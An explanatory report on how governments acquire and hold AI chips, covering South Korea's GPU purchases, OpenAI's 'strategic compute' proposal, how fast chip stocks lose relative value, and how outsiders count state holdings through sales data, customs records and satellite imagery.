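# Government stockpiling of AI chips: how states build up computing power, and what it reveals about their military and strategic aims

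## What is a government stockpile of AI chips, and how does it differ from an oil reserve?

A government stockpile of AI chips is a supply of processors used for artificial intelligence that a state owns, has paid for, or has a right to use, whether the chips are running or in storage. Governments have been building such supplies on a large scale since 2025. In February of that year, South Korea's acting president, Choi Sang-mok, announced that the country would secure 10,000 high-performance graphics processing units (GPUs, the common name for the AI chips that Nvidia and AMD design) by the end of the year. Choi said competition in AI was turning into "a full-scale rivalry between national innovation ecosystems", according to a Reuters report carried by China Daily, *South Korea aims to secure 10,000 GPUs for national AI computing center* (2025). The word "stockpile" came from the press.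 *South Korea wants to stockpile 10,000 GPUs* (Lim, 2025) compared the plan to the fuel and food that governments ordinarily keep in reserve.

A state can store AI chips in a warehouse, as it might store fuel or food, but it can also obtain compute (computing capacity available for AI work) by running its own supercomputer, backing a company that runs one, or signing a contract with a cloud provider. How it obtains compute matters to anyone trying to infer its aims from its purchases. AI chips are dual-use, meaning the same chip can do civilian or military work. A government that learns only that a rival has acquired 10,000 of them may assume they are for military use and start buying too. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind.

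### What a chip needs before it is useful

An AI chip, or accelerator, does many simple calculations at once, mostly multiplications and additions. Developers link thousands of these chips together for training and inference. Training makes a model and can take weeks. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. A government that runs a model it has bought from a company needs chips only for inference.

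*What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, describes how AI chips are designed, made and used. Nvidia, Google and a few other companies design the chips, and nearly all the world's supply passes through the factories of the Taiwanese company TSMC. TSMC combines the processors with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast stacked memory that the chips require. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most HBM. It is the most expensive component, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest limit on how many AI chips the industry could produce, so even a government with the money to buy chips might have to wait for memory.

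A finished chip needs electricity, cooling and a building to run. At full load it draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. According to Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales*, a whole data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips, because the rest of the server equipment and the facility also use electricity, so 10,000 chips need roughly 20 megawatts. Epoch AI points out that where the grid cannot supply enough power, expensive chips sit in warehouses. A full warehouse may therefore reflect a lack of power rather than preparation for a crisis.

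Analysts compare supplies of AI chips in H100-equivalents because the performance of a single chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, which makes the number of chips a poor measure. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

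The unit is based on chips' on-paper specifications, and real performance can differ. In particular, it leaves out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, both of which matter for inference. The Inference Performance Index, listed among the November 2026 reports on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, includes them.

Dates in news reports also need checking, because the reports often confuse tenders, awards and deliveries. A tender is a published request to buy, an award is the choice of a supplier, and a delivery is the arrival of the goods. Years can pass between tender and delivery, and even delivered chips may sit unused for some time. Epoch AI, for example, tries to count chips that are ready for installation, which may not yet be online.

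### Four things the word covers

In the plainest sense, a stockpile is a supply of chips that a government stores unplugged for future need. This would be the idea of an oil reserve applied directly to computing.

A state may instead own chips that run every day. South Korea's sixth national supercomputer, Han-gang, went into operation in November 2026 at KISTI, a state research institute, as Telecompaper's *South Korea launches 614-petaflop national supercomputer* reported. The state decides who gets time on a machine like this, and in an emergency it could in principle put other jobs on hold to run an urgent one.

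A state-backed company can also own the chips, as with South Korea's National AI Computing Center. 서 (2026) reports in the Korean-language article *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축* that the government, a public investment fund and a consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, set up a joint company in June 2026 to build and run the centre. It aims to have 15,000 advanced AI chips by 2028 and to offer computing to businesses, universities and research institutes at a reasonable price. The state's control over the chips depends on the company's rules, and the private partners will presumably want customers to keep them in use.

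A state can also reserve rights to computing power on a commercial cloud without owning any hardware. *정부, 민간 AIDC서 GPU서비스 직접 조달…공공 클라우드 개방 가속* (최, September 2026) reported that a government data centre in Daegu would draw GPU capacity from a Samsung SDS site in Dongtan over a dedicated line. South Korea's government had previously kept public systems closed for security reasons, and this was the first time it had taken GPU service directly from an outside private AI data centre. The value of such a right in a crisis depends on the contract and on how many other customers have a claim to the same chips.

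All four arrangements give the state a legal claim. Merely having a large cloud industry on its territory does not, though a government might choose to put those private chips to military use. This possibility is called latent capacity, and a count of government chips leaves it out. Official announcements tend to obscure whether the state has such a claim, because governments present purchases, subsidies and foreign investments all as sovereign AI projects, meaning government-backed projects to build AI computing, models or data at home for stated national interests.

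### What South Korea's 10,000 chips turned out to be

As announced, the plan came closest to the state-backed company. Lim reported that Seoul would acquire the chips through a public-private partnership and speed up the launch of the national computing centre, then due to open in 2027. Silicon UK's *South Korea To Buy 10,000 GPUs For National AI Hub* distinguished these 10,000 chips from another 8,000 for a national supercomputer, which would be the state's own fleet. Seoul wanted Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the H200. The order was large for South Korea, which had only about 2,000 H100s at the end of 2023.

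South Korea's actual purchase differed from the plan. Using a supplementary budget in 2025, the government secured 10,104 GPUs, made up of 7,848 of Nvidia's newer B200s and 2,256 H200s. It allocated them to 215 projects in industry, universities, research institutes and national AI programmes, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, which relays the Korean news agency Newsis. Construction of the centre meant to house the 10,000 GPUs originally planned began only in August 2026.

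Users get access to the government's chips but do not take possession of them. *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원* (최, 2026) explains that when the state offered 480 newer B300 chips in October 2026, each successful applicant got free use of one to four servers for 43 days.

In October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced that the South Korean government's share of a wider programme, more than 50,000 GPUs, would be split between the national centre and three private firms, NHN Cloud, Kakao and Naver Cloud. The country's first "stockpile" was thus a set of chips in active use, which the state paid for and allocates to individual projects.

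Nobody stored these chips on purpose, but many are underused. Telecompaper put the share in use at 51.8% in September 2026, and *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* (남 and 한, 2026) reported that 70% of government-supported GPUs ran at less than half of capacity. Idle chips could serve as a reserve if the government could reassign them quickly, but otherwise they are wasted. Seoul has kept buying more, and in November 2026 Nvidia reaffirmed a commitment of up to 260,000 GPUs for the country, according to *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (The Korea Times, 2026).

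### OpenAI's comparison with the petroleum reserve

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a prominent advocate of treating compute like oil. On 26 May 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both houses of the US Congress, urging them to secure "strategic compute" (Lehane, 2026). He used the term for a dedicated and ready supply of the chips, data centres, energy infrastructure and technical operators needed to run the most advanced AI systems.

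The argument is mostly about timing, because AI models improve within months while new computing capacity takes much longer to build. A government that orders machines only after a powerful model appears will be unable to run that model when it needs to, and its network defenders will still be preparing for the last jump in capability when the next one arrives. Lehane's example of having capacity ready in advance is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because it already existed, researchers there could run OpenAI's o3 for national security work while the model was still among the best available. Lehane calls this an exception and cites press reports of a chip shortage at US spy agencies.

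Lehane compares strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the emergency store of crude oil that the US government keeps as protection against "supply disruptions and geopolitical coercion". Strategic compute would give the government assured access to another critical resource. Lehane concedes that "there are distinctions" between the two but does not explain them.

OpenAI stands to gain, because a government with more machines for running frontier models is a bigger customer for the companies that sell those models. The letter also promotes OpenAI's own cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, and ends with an offer to help. However, OpenAI needs chips too, and a government with a large purchasing programme would compete with it for them. The point about lead times could still be right, but OpenAI, as a seller, has little reason to dwell on how its product differs from oil.

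One difference concerns who depends on whom. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare AI with the oil concessions of the 20th-century Middle East, under which foreign companies contracted with governments to reach a resource in the ground. AI companies instead bring the resource with them and offer it for sale. Yew and colleagues argue that this apparent reversal can hide a similar vulnerability, because the buyer still relies on a foreign company's technology. The supplier's government may also be able to restrict supply through export controls, laws that require a licence to sell listed goods or services to listed countries or buyers.

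### How fast a stock of chips ages

Crude oil stored underground for twenty years still yields about as much fuel as it would have on the first day. Its price changes, but it doesn't become obsolete, because newly produced oil holds about the same amount of energy. Burning oil uses it up, so a government that wants oil for an emergency has to leave it in storage until then.

Apart from wear, running a chip doesn't use it up the way burning oil does. Keeping it in storage therefore saves little, and the computing it could have done in that time is lost for good. In this respect, a chip is more like a power station than a barrel of oil.

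Meanwhile, better chips come on the market. Epoch AI finds that computation per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. A government that had bought 10,000 H100s at their 2022 price of $34,000 each and stored them would have spent $340 million. Two and a half years later, on that trend, the same capacity would have cost about $170 million new. Old chips also use scarce electricity less efficiently. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020. Chips also have a short useful life for the most demanding work. Among leading chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

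A simple formula shows what happens to a holder that stops buying. Let the holder own a share *s* of the world's AI compute, and let the world's stock grow *g*-fold each year. After *t* years the holder still has the same chips, but the world total is *g*^*t* times as large, so the holder's share has fallen to

*s* / *g*^*t*.

In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put annual growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold. With *g* = 2.6, a holder that stops buying keeps 38% of its original share after one year and 15% after two, so its share halves about every nine months. The growth rate varies. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled during 2025, and growth could slow if factories or power supplies fail to keep up. The table shows how much of the original share remains at the latest rate, the 2025 rate and an assumed slower rate of doubling each year.

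| Years without buying | Growth of 2× a year (assumed) | 2.6× (latest) | 3× (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 11% |
| 3 | 13% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's total AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The 10,000 H100s in the South Korean plan, as Choi first announced it, would have been about one part in 1,500 of that. If the world's total grew 2.6-fold a year and South Korea bought no more chips, its share would fall to about one part in 10,000 after two years. To hold its share steady, a government must each year add *g* − 1 times what it already has, where *g* is the annual growth factor. For South Korea that means 16,000 H100-equivalents in the first year and 41,600 in the second, though newer chips would provide that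 capacity with fewer units.

In the letter, Lehane asks for compute that is "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control", and describes the need as going beyond a single round of funding. Unlike oil, the chips must be replaced every few years, so a chip reserve is a permanent item in the budget, and a growing one if the government aims to keep pace with the rest of the world.

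Whether a government should aim to keep pace depends on what it uses the chips for. The formula measures relative position, but 10,000 H100s do as much arithmetic in 2028 as they did in 2025. That may be enough for a ministry that translates documents, for example. The ministry may even get more from the same machines over time, because models are becoming more efficient, and Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's frontier quickly. Keeping pace matters more when defending a network against an opponent who uses the newest models, because the opponent's capacity grows too. For AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, a stockpile loses ground faster than the table shows. Epoch AI's inference index shows the world's capacity for such work growing 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a holder that stopped buying would have 22% of its original share after one year and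 less than 5% after two.

### Access in a shortage

In normal times, then, assured access is a better model for a chip stockpile than storage, because computing power does run short. Leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can buy. Epoch AI thinks a "compute crunch" is probably near if current trends continue, and expects it to raise the price of access to the most capable systems. In a shortage, a ministry that rents computing by the hour would have to outbid other customers, while one that already runs its own chips or has a cloud contract guaranteeing it priority would not.

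With a contract, unlike a fleet, the provider can pay to replace old hardware. But the government will not find out how firm the guarantee is until every other customer wants the same machines.

In the formula, a stockpile loses share only because of *g*, the growth of everybody else's stock. If a war or an earthquake shut TSMC's factories in Taiwan, that growth would slow towards zero once the chips already in the pipeline had arrived. *g* would then approach 1, and existing fleets would keep their share for as long as the stoppage lasted. Chips behave most like oil in an embargo in this case, which is a point in Lehane's favour. Even then, the government would want its chips installed beforehand, with power and staff, because building a data centre takes far longer than opening a valve on an oil reserve.

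An embargo against a single country works differently because the rest of the world goes on buying. The target's share shrinks at the full rate, and it cannot replace its chips. A government that expects to lose its supplier may sensibly buy more chips than it can plug in and store the rest until its data centres are ready. The chips will age in storage, but the government may not get another chance to buy them.

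## How many AI chips do governments hold, and how well can outsiders count them?

Governments hold a small and probably shrinking part of the world's AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data to classify about 500 large AI systems by owner. Systems owned by a government body or a university count as public, and those owned by a company count as private. Jointly owned systems count as mixed, as do private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. The public share of total performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in March 2025, while the private share rose from under 40% to about 80%.

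Governments kept building during those years, but companies built faster. The performance of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold. In 2019 the largest AI supercomputers were scientific machines such as the US Department of Energy's Summit. By March 2025 the largest known public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its models.

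Public holdings were modest in absolute terms. The American, Chinese and European Union systems in the dataset added up to about one million H100-equivalents. The public share, fifteen percent, was roughly 150,000, fewer than the 200,000 H100s and H200s in Colossus alone.

The true public share could be much lower than 15%. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and they probably found a much larger share of government systems than of company ones, because governments publish more about their projects. If they missed no public systems, those systems would make up 15% of the 10–20% they found, or 1.5–3% of world capacity. If they missed public and private systems at the same rate, the public share would be 15%. The true share is probably between these estimates, unless some state had large secret systems that no public source mentioned.

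Later measurements mostly cover companies and countries. A Federal Reserve (2026) note used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters up to July 2025 and warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Extrapolating from the growth rates of the leading public and private systems, the public share would be about 9% in late 2026, though government programmes announced since 2025 could have slowed its decline.

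Sovereign AI projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but companies appear to own most of those chips. The 15% that Pilz and colleagues found matches only by coincidence, because it measures a stock of machines rather than a year of sales.

### Owner, location, operator and maker

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Epoch AI uses "ownership" informally, to mean control, and credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, so they own very little in these figures. A ministry that rents chips from Amazon isn't counted as their owner either, so the data miss any government stockpile held through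 cloud contracts.

The ownership data has no separate category for governments. Their chips fall under "Other", along with those of specialised AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave, businesses that buy their own hardware, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) breaks down the 20.2 million chips in the data. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to named companies, 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. On those figures, governments outside China could own at most about 17% of the chips. The real share must be much lower, because specialised cloud companies probably make up the largest part of "Other". The "China" category covers all mainland Chinese buyers, and Epoch AI does not estimate how much of their compute belongs to the Chinese state.

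Counting chips by location also shows American dominance. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share was 78% for the first half of 2026 alone, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). A country's share by location can be higher or lower than its share by ownership. For example, a data centre that Microsoft builds in Europe adds to Europe's share by location and to America's share by ownership. China's 1.12 million chips are under 6% of the ownership total, compared with about 10% by location. Smuggled chips, which Epoch AI leaves out of its main ownership figures, may explain part of the difference.

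China's share also depends on the unit. It has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, 何 reports, but only about 10% of the computing power, because its buyers rely more on weaker models. Two recent figures show how large the effect can be. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPU chips it supplies to Google, which Epoch AI counts as 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 for each chip. Huawei is putting up a building in Inner Mongolia with room for 100,000 of its Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI assumes that 76% of the space will be full, which means 76,000 chips, and expects them to add about 37,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.49 for each chip. The conversion for an order of 100,000 chips is then

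100,000 TPUs × 2.5 = 250,000 H100-equivalents

100,000 Ascend 950DTs × 0.49 = 49,000 H100-equivalents.

An estimate of computing power based only on a headline chip count can therefore be off by a factor of five. South Korea's government bought 10,104 GPUs in 2025. Even if each performed as well as one of those TPUs, together they would equal about 25,000 H100-equivalents, under 0.2% of the world's total at the start of 2026.

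Comparisons between countries also depend on the numerical precision used to measure computing power. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the United States had about five times China's capacity in 16-bit operations, but nearly eight times in H100-equivalents, which give more weight to chips with fast 8-bit modes.

A government may have limited authority over the AI chips on its soil. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States and recorded who operated each one. Because chip numbers were rarely public, the study weighted the projects by investment, which totalled $360 billion. US companies operated projects worth 48% of that total, and domestic companies 11%. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share was 56% and the domestic share 19%.

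The operator's nationality matters because states claim legal authority over their own companies abroad. Both the United States and China have passed laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity stands on American soil. If US companies also run 48% of the remaining 46%, the US government may have some legal reach over

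0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76,

or 76% of world capacity. This is a rough figure, because it takes investment as a proxy for compute and because Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator for 36% of the value. US companies operated about 75% of the value that did have a known operator. If they run the same proportion of the rest, the result rises to nearly 90%. On the other hand, public information on Chinese data centres is scarce, and a fuller count of them would pull it down. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the large government purchases of 2025 and 2026. In any case, a legal claim is weaker than control. The host government has its own claim to the same building, and the company in the middle may resist both.

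It is even harder to identify who uses the chips. Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres abroad, and a count of chips in China would not include it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without a rule requiring providers to identify their customers.

Very few companies make AI chips. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed GPUs in every AI project whose hardware they had information on. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's usable supply is 73 times Huawei's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has nevertheless overtaken Nvidia on paper as the leading source of AI computing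 power within China, after Nvidia's official exports to the country paused. A government outside China can own its chips, keep them at home and run them with its own staff, but still need an American supplier for the next generation.

### Sales accounts and customs records

Most estimates of the world's total stock of AI chips begin with company accounts. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI hardware, works out which types of chip the company was shipping at the time, and divides by estimated prices. It then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs.

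The main weakness in the estimated total is price, because Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer pays. If the true average price were 10% below the estimate, the same revenue would mean about 11% more chips. Nvidia's accounts also record a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a server assembler rather than the final owner, so dividing the total among owners takes further guesswork from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. To account for the uncertainty, Epoch AI runs its model many times with different assumptions and publishes the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Its method works best for a few very large buyers whose spending is public. Buyers such as a defence ministry that uses a contractor would be the hardest to identify.

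Any such count also goes out of date quickly. The ownership data stop at the end of 2025. If the world's AI compute has kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, more than half of today's total reached buyers after that date.

Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on Nvidia's accounts. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so almost every chip crosses a border before anyone uses it. Epoch AI tracks these exports and adds an estimate of China's domestic production to estimate each country's share. The records show which country received the chips, but not whether the final user was a private company or a military.

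Customs records from different countries also conflict. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the mismatch as a possible sign of smuggling. The gap also shows how much trade records can miss when outsiders use them to count a government's chips. At the 2022 price of $34,000 per H100, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 94,000 chips, or somewhat fewer after paying for the rest of each server.

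### Satellite images and the Horinger site

Outsiders can use satellite images to help estimate how many chips a large data centre holds. One example is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes as one of the largest in China by AI computing capacity. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on a building indicates how much power the machines inside can draw. An observer who also knows which chips are there and how many of the racks are full can estimate the number of chips from that power.

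Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* record tracks the site building by building. Land clearing began in three zones in October 2023. Two of the zones later acquired the heavy cooling that AI needs, and the third did not, so Epoch AI leaves it out. To judge whether a finished building is running, the analysts look for signs such as spinning cooling fans, which leave a coloured smear in satellite images because the cameras record different colours at slightly different moments. They also noted water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked out front. They concluded that one building was running by June 2025, another by May 2026 and a third by August 2026.

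Together the three buildings hold an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, and their computing equipment draws 170 megawatts. Their combined capacity is about 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to raise the total to 104,000 in December 2026. It based that date on a local government notice that Huawei had filed for completion in September, and allowed three months to install the servers.

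The estimate depends on how full the racks are and which chips they hold, neither of which satellite images can show. Epoch AI assumes that 76% of the racks are full, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. The August total would be about 107,000 H100-equivalents if every rack were full, and 53,000 if half were. The type of chip matters even more. Huawei's chips use about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice as much as an H100 server uses for the same amount of computing. An observer who saw 170 megawatts of cooling and assumed Nvidia chips would estimate around 170,000 H100-equivalents, double the likely figure.

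Horinger was also a fairly easy case. The site opened with an official ceremony, Huawei publishes documents about the servers it uses there, and officials announce each stage. Even so, Epoch AI can name the chips' owner but not their users. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many kinds of customer, and an image of a roof can't show whether the Chinese military is one of them.

Electricity records could in principle supplement the pictures, since a data centre draws a high load day and night, whereas an office building's use falls after working hours. However, a foreign observer would need the utility's cooperation, and the load alone would not be enough to identify an AI site because other users have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten list metal smelters, chip factories and paper mills, and cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone,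 some drawing as much as 500 megawatts.

### How large a stock could a state hide?

Koopmanschap and Barten offer a rough ceiling on how many chips a state could be hiding. About 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips in the ownership data had no named company as their owner. They judge that researchers could trace many of these with more work, which would leave on the order of a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. Those chips are spread around the world and most presumably belong to ordinary businesses missing from the data, so a single state's hidden stock would be some fraction of the million.

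Fewer chips can go unnoticed when they are running at a single site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that open methods can mostly find a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide it. By their figures, a site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In a test they cite, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Smaller sites resemble ordinary commercial buildings and employ fewer people who might talk.

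A state that tried to hide its chips could conceal more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect a site near the top of that range to be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that the 10,000 threshold rests on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Still, a determined government might be able to hide as many chips as South Korea bought in 2025.

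Chips in storage draw no power and need no cooling, so human sources and shipping records are more useful than satellites for counting them. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. If the number is right, journalists revealed a stock outside any data centre that was several times larger than all the public AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues found in early 2025.

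Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They add that developers are learning to train one model across several sites, so a search for a single huge building could miss important computing capacity. The supply chain is easier to watch because few companies take part in it. With the consent of the state under inspection, inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed.

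Scher and Thiergart also discuss chips that report their location. Such a chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it was. The weak point is the secret digital key that identifies the chip, since anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. According to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), US policymakers increasingly favour location checks as a way to enforce export controls. Governments outside the United States might well hesitate to stockpile chips that report to a foreign regulator.

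Tracking works best for chips that have not yet been made, and Koopmanschap and Barten regard new production as controllable. Chips that buyers already hold are harder to track because a state could leave some out of its declaration. Without new supply, though, a hidden stock would fall behind over time, as any other stock would.

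## Why do governments want chips of their own?

Governments give many reasons for buying AI chips, and one purchase often serves several of them. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts the aims of the sovereign AI projects in CNAS's index into security, the economy, culture and autonomy. The index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. Of the projects added in the first half of 2026, 80% were for infrastructure such as data centres, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

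Four categories are too few to infer a purpose from a purchase, because "security" could cover anything from a canton's confidential letters to a weapons programme. Dividing them further gives eight motives, each of which would lead a government to buy somewhat differently.

### Supply in a shortage, and the case for renting

Already having chips became a bigger advantage in 2026, when chip production overtook electricity as the tightest limit on new AI capacity, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). TSMC needs two to four years to build a factory, and it reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Rich companies can absorb higher prices, but CNAS warns that scientists may not be able to. Congress approved $30 million for a programme that gives American researchers computing time in 2026, when the largest cloud companies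 planned to invest about $690 billion.

South Korea's science minister, Yoo Sang-im, made a similar case in March 2025, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Emphasizes Urgent Need for Supplementary Budget*, a machine translation that gets the minister's name wrong. Yoo said that universities, research institutes and startups were struggling without adequate machines, and that falling nine months behind in AI was like falling three years behind at the earlier pace. In December, vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said that swings in chip prices would not change the country's purchase plans, according to Choonsik Yoo's *South Korea fast-tracks GPU imports, eyes major rollout of domestic chips* (2025).

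Critics of ownership reply that a government can usually rent computing for less. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation that the former British prime minister founded, advises leaders to secure access to the best systems and to "resist the urge to own every model and data centre". Whether renting is cheaper depends mostly on how busy the chips are. Suppose an owned chip costs *c* for each hour of its life and does useful work for a fraction *u* of those hours. A renter pays a price *r*, but only for the hours it uses. Owning is then cheaper only if

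*c* / *u* < *r*.

The Korea Times (2025) reported a budget of 1.46 trillion won ($1.03 billion) for South Korea's 2025 purchase of 10,104 GPUs, or about $102,000 per GPU, including some infrastructure. Over four years of continuous use, each chip would cost about $2.90 an hour. If only 51.8% of the chips were in use, the share reported for September 2026, each hour of use would cost about $5.60, and electricity and staff may add to that. At that level of use, renting would have saved South Korea money at any price below about $5.60 an hour.

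However, *r* can rise. Computing normally gets cheaper as better chips arrive, but CNAS cites market data showing that an H100 cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. A contract that guarantees capacity in a crisis would presumably also charge for idle hours and so remove much of the saving. Governments can combine the two approaches. Digital Today reported that South Korea was leasing GPUs from private cloud companies while it waited for the ones it was buying.

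Buying during a shortage also makes it worse for everyone else. CNAS notes that during the chip shortage that followed the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting enough, and manufacturers expanded to meet the inflated demand. Governments could cause the same problem if they all buy early for safety.

### Data too secret for a public cloud

Governments can't legally or safely send some of their data to an ordinary cloud provider. France's armed forces ministry bought a classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, for this reason. Bertrand Rondepierre, who heads the ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, told the ministry in an interview that the agency handled highly sensitive data every day and needed powerful machines cleared for "secret" material. France had no such machines at the time. Asgard now sits in a hardened military site near Paris, according to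 Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard*, and the models it trains cannot leave a secure environment.

A state can also rent secure computing. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) describes "air-gapped" clouds, which Google, Microsoft and Amazon install in secure buildings, cut off from their global networks and in some cases from the internet. Staff with security clearance run them, and Amazon supplies infrastructure to Britain's intelligence agencies. The paper adds that observers question how isolated these systems are. Secrecy explains why a government wants an isolated system, but since it can rent one, secrecy alone doesn't explain why it wants to own one.

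Governments can also have civilian reasons for secrecy. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than a version of Meta's Llama.

### Protection against being cut off

A foreign provider might withdraw its service, or its government might order it to. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) warn that armed forces without computing power at home could lose access to it in a crisis, when they need it most. Catherine Vautrin, France's armed forces minister, used this reasoning when she declared defence AI an essential security interest. In a text republished by AASSDN, an association of former French intelligence staff, she says the ministry must be sovereign in designing and operating its systems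 and must control its dependencies.

Governments have some reason to worry about relying on foreign computing power. In January 2025 the United States announced caps on exports of computing power to most of the world. It later rescinded them, but Egan (2025) points out in *Global Compute and National Security* that the caps had shown other countries that Washington was able and willing to control their access. US export controls also delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Commercial decisions can have a similar effect, as when OpenAI shelved its Stargate data centre project in Britain.

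Buying chips may do little to solve this. CNAS argues that a national data centre only moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index. More than three-fifths of all projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all projects, involve a US company. Liu and Turobov (2026) also caution in *AI supply chain country report* that a government does not control an activity just because it happens on the country's territory or is run by a domestic company.

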